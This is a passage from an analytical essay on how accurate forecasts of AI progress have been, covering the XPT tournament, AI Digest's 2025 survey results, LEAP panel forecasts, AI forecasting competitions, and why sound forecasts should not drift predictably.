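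In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU, and their predictions were far too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that they were too low again in a follow-up contest about 2023. It adds that AI experts had underestimated progress even more than the superforecasters, the reverse of the XPT, where the experts were closer. MMLU scores rose quickly, from about 43% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023.

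Over all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Climate technology may help to explain why the experts' lead disappeared. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was only 0.01 million. Specialists were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts may therefore have been more accurate partly because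 they were optimistic about their own subject.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules that need no expertise, one assuming that nothing will change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which favours such rules. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Educated members of the public did far worse than any of these, scoring at about the XPT's 3rd percentile.

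### Near-term accuracy and long-term views

The institute hoped to use the scores to learn whose long-term forecasts to trust. It divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero. With 38 questions and participants of such similar skill, the comparison could have missed a modest link. It also covered only risks, so it doesn't directly test whether accurate forecasters expect AGI earlier or later.

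Months of argument did not produce agreement about dates either. During the tournament, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' central estimates for the arrival of "advanced AI" fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts rose by 35%. Only nine AI experts answered this question, so one or two people changing their minds could explain the increase. The superforecasters may also have converged on the wrong date.

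Some of the long-range forecasts were also inconsistent. In a questionnaire after the tournament, the institute asked for the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. The median answer was 3.8% among superforecasters and 15% among AI experts. A separate question asked about growth of that size by 2100 without mentioning AI, and the medians were lower, at 3% and 5%, even though the period was longer and included the years to 2070. Mentioning AI seems to have raised the estimates.

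As an input for explicit models, the superforecasters predicted that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 6% to 11% a year, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, while Epoch AI estimated 34% to 91%. Over five years, 11% growth multiplies spending by 1.7, 34% by 4.3 and 91% by about 25. Epoch AI's figures are also estimates, so the comparison doesn't measure the superforecasters' accuracy. But the gap helps explain why Cotra's model gave such late dates when Hadshar and the institute ran it with the superforecasters' numbers.

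### AI Digest's forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers how far AI would get by the end of 2025. Most of the 421 respondents came from its newsletter or its posts on X. Nearly three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, but four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. These views are fairly common among people who work on AI safety, but the expected dates are much earlier than the pooled date of 2042 in the latest AI Impacts round.

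Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The starting levels below include scores from OpenAI's o3, which the company announced while people were still answering:

| Question | Starting level | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research engineering (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
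| Cybench, finding security flaws | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

This record is much better than the XPT's. Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact, one was too high, and only the Cybench forecast missed by as much as 20 points. Some respondents had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because good results might suggest that their models were dangerous. Others thought the test was hard and did not extend the trend in its scores.

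The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. The median forecast was roughly 30% below the final result among people who answered before o3 raised the record from 2% to about 25%, and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The overall median was right because it combined forecasts from people who had not seen o3's result with forecasts from people who overreacted to it. Epoch AI's analyst also overreacted, predicting in May that the score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year.

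The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, partly because AI Digest's starting figure was out of date. That figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given $21.8 billion from the correct starting figure. The outdated figure therefore accounts for about 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

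Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official danger ratings for its models. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the medians had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% for each.

AI Digest let people add 80% ranges, and a little over a third did so correctly. For each question, this is the share of ranges that contained the result:

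| Question | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 87% |
| OSWorld | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Public concern | 73% |
| Cybench | 70% |
| Revenue | 58% |

About 77% of the 906 ranges contained the actual result, close to the 80% that people claimed and better than in the laboratory experiments, where 80% ranges were right 39% to 68% of the time. This is the most encouraging evidence so far that people can state their uncertainty about AI sensibly. But the ranges covered only seven results, and the people who gave them may have been more careful than those who didn't. The ranges for revenue, where growth departed furthest from what people expected, were also much too narrow.

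People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted faster progress on the five tests than people who expected it later. Their forecasts scored slightly lower, averaging −0.014 compared with +0.059 for the others, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2 (higher is better). If the groups were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time. A year of results therefore gave no good reason to prefer one group's date for HLMI to the other's.

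The survey also covered only part of the range of opinion. Since 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, most of the "later" group still had short timelines compared with the wider field. The results therefore don't show whether someone who expects HLMI in 2100 would have done better or worse than both groups.

AI Digest has opened a 2026 edition, and a second year should help to show whether the good test forecasts were a fluke.

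### Early results from LEAP

Some forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel looked too low within months. One concerned LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. In the paper that introduced the test, also called *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the best model solved none of the hard problems without outside tools. In late 2025 the median expert on the panel predicted that the best score on those problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the round closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. This matched the experts' 2030 forecast years early and means the 2026 result will be at least 33%. However, a quarter of the superforecasters on the panel had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

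A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five solved. Four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. Five out of 15 is compatible with an underlying success rate from about 15% to 58%. The question also asks for the *best* score, so one model's luck can raise the result. The forecast was clearly too low as an answer to that question, but it is weaker evidence about the experts' grasp of programming ability than the gap between 14% and 33% suggests.

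The median expert forecast that the time horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 began to look too low even sooner. On 8 May, while the round was still open, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That already exceeded the public's median forecast of 3 hours. The experts' median would be right only if the record rose by less than 10% in the remaining seven and a half months. If the record doubled every seven months, the pace implied by the experts' forecast, it would end the year near 6.7 hours.

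Results like these overstate how often forecasts are too cautious, because those errors show up first. If AI reaches a score before the predicted date of 2030, the forecast was clearly too cautious, but nobody can be sure that a forecast was too optimistic until 2030 arrives. The record of guesses about human-level AI has the opposite bias, because a dated prediction there could only fail or remain open. Checking the milestones in the AI Impacts surveys today would also make the forecasts look too cautious. *The AI Risk Spectrum* presents the 2022 round as another case of experts underestimating AI, but tasks that machines mastered early would dominate the count until more of the predicted dates had passed.

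### A date that has arrived

At least one forecast of when machines would match people can already be checked. In late 2025, Nate Silver, who made his name forecasting elections, said AI would take 10 to 15 years to predict events as well as the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The median superforecaster on the LEAP panel later expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the institute's test of this ability, by 2028. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objects that the institute's summary of those answers gives a very different impression from the full report.

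By July 2026 the institute was saying that AI agents had probably matched skilled humans on ForecastBench, where the two groups' scores were statistically indistinguishable (Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth (Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). But Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals finished slightly ahead of the ten best bots, by a margin that could easily be luck, and that four of the professionals individually beat every bot.

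Cowen's guess therefore looks good and Silver's looks far too long, unless "match" means winning consistently. One success proves little about Cowen's judgement. People can still argue about whether machines have matched humans yet, even though the ability is narrow and the test is numerical.

Famous predictions about AI in the workplace have often overestimated progress instead. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions, had settled five by September 2026. Four had failed, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The only one that came true was that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, which the XPT's superforecasters had considered very unlikely. Because the site selects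 the loudest predictions, its results don't show how often AI forecasts in general come true. They do fit a remark by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect but useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. The revenue figures for 2025 count against that view, since even AI Digest's enthusiasts expected far less revenue than AI companies earned.

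### Why a sound forecast should not drift

A well-calibrated forecaster's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold next year, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. If she expects next year's news to raise her probability on average, she already has a reason to raise it today. Her past revisions therefore can't be used to predict the direction of her next one. People often read the movement of forecasts as evidence in this way, for example when surveys keep giving earlier dates and they assume the next one will too, and adopt its answer now.

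Suppose she gives AGI a 50% chance by 2040 and thinks there is an 80% chance of encouraging news that would take her to 60%. The other 20% of the time, she must fall to 10%:

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%.

A forecaster can revise her estimate upwards four times out of five without being at fault, as long as her rare downward revisions are four times as large as her usual upward ones.

This rule is exact for the chance of an event by a fixed deadline. It holds only roughly for the median year, which can move in a predictable direction while the event fails to happen. If AGI has the same 6.7% chance of arriving every year, the median is always ten years away, so each year without AGI pushes it one year later. This shift is consistent with the forecaster's original estimate. She began with a 50% chance of AGI within ten years: a 6.7% chance in the first year, plus a 93.3% chance of no AGI that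 year times a 46.4% chance in the following nine. If the first year passes without AGI, her chance for the original deadline falls to 46.4%, and her median moves past it. Years with little news therefore tend to move a sound median later, and it moves earlier only when news of progress outweighs the effect of another year without AGI.

The AI Impacts medians for HLMI went from 2061 to 2060, 2047 and then 2042. The 13-year move between 2022 and 2023 was a fairly modest change in probability, though it can look like an admission of error. In 2022, researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. The 2023 curve reaches 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110, which puts it at roughly 60% in 2060. An increase of about ten percentage points is a reasonable response to a year that included ChatGPT and GPT-4. The median moved so far because the curve is nearly flat in the middle of the century, so a small change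 in probability shifts the median by many years.

Metaculus forecasts have moved in both directions. On 31 October 2022, the median forecast for "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass a short list of tests, was 2028. It later moved to 2027, and by July 2026 it had moved back to August 2028. Over the same period, the median for a stricter question moved from 2040 to October 2032. Someone could therefore argue that timelines are lengthening or shortening, depending on which question they quote.

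Neither series contains enough revisions to establish a drift. If every revision were equally likely to go either way, three survey medians in a row would move earlier one time in eight, and the first of those moves was only one year. With ten independent revisions, nine or more would go in the same direction by chance only about 2% of the time. But forecasters rarely revise independently. The survey respondents, Metaculus users and Cotra all saw the same rapid improvement in language models. If three forecasters shorten their timelines because of one product, treating their revisions as separate evidence counts the same news three times.

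In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the research organisation RAND gives more weight to the common direction, arguing that the shift is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and computing models all show it independently. Later in the review, it warns that forecasting communities share social networks and incentives and can make correlated errors, which undermines the claim of independence.

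Individual people's revisions look less like a drift. In 2025 Kokotajlo moved his dates later, and in 2026 he moved them earlier. The LEAP panel twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, nine months apart, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people barely changed their ratings, but the small average rise hides large changes in both directions. The institute found that 15% of participants raised their rating by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one.

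### From next year's scores to HLMI

RAND's 2026 review lists "No resolved forecasts" first among the obstacles to checking anyone's calibration on AGI. It adds that people who are well calibrated about next year's test scores can still be badly calibrated about a distant, loosely defined event. It also finds no empirical basis for deciding how to weigh knowledge of AI against forecasting skill. The near tie between experts and superforecasters in the XPT has not settled that question.

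According to the review, language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) did the primary drafting, and human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. Some of its details are wrong. It repeats Armstrong and Sotala's finding that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, which rested on the misread column. It also says that FAOL requires economic deployment, although AI Impacts asked only when people *could* build the machines. Neither error weakens the argument about resolved forecasts.

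A good record on ordinary questions is some evidence of forecasting skill. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms found that the pooled probabilities generally matched how often events happened, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). But forecasts on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased, and the forecasts covered periods from hours to years ahead. The new AI forecasters have the same limitation, and researchers still need to learn how their success declines on less familiar kinds of question, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AIs did significantly worse when asked how one event would change the chance of another.

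Even perfect forecasts of next year's scores would leave the date of HLMI very uncertain. Suppose two forecasters agree that the time horizon will next double in four months. One thinks every later doubling will also take four months, and the other thinks each will take 10% longer than the last. After a year their predictions differ by only 19%, much less than METR's uncertainty about a single model, so a year of scores could not show which forecaster is right. Yet if HLMI needs 20 doublings (an invented number), the first forecaster expects it in 6.7 years and the second in 19.

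They may also disagree about whether 20 is the right number, and no test score can settle that. According to RAND's review, a system better than people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what remains in the other 20%. This problem is severe for HLMI, which requires machines to do every task. The tests in AI Digest's survey cover programming, mathematics, security and simple computer use. Forecasters can learn to predict those scores very well without learning anything about the task that machines will take longest to master.

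The next XPT questions resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists, how many people in rich countries are in the labour force, and what share of the American economy is software and information services. These questions will test forecasts made eight years ahead, and they relate more closely to real work than any test score does.
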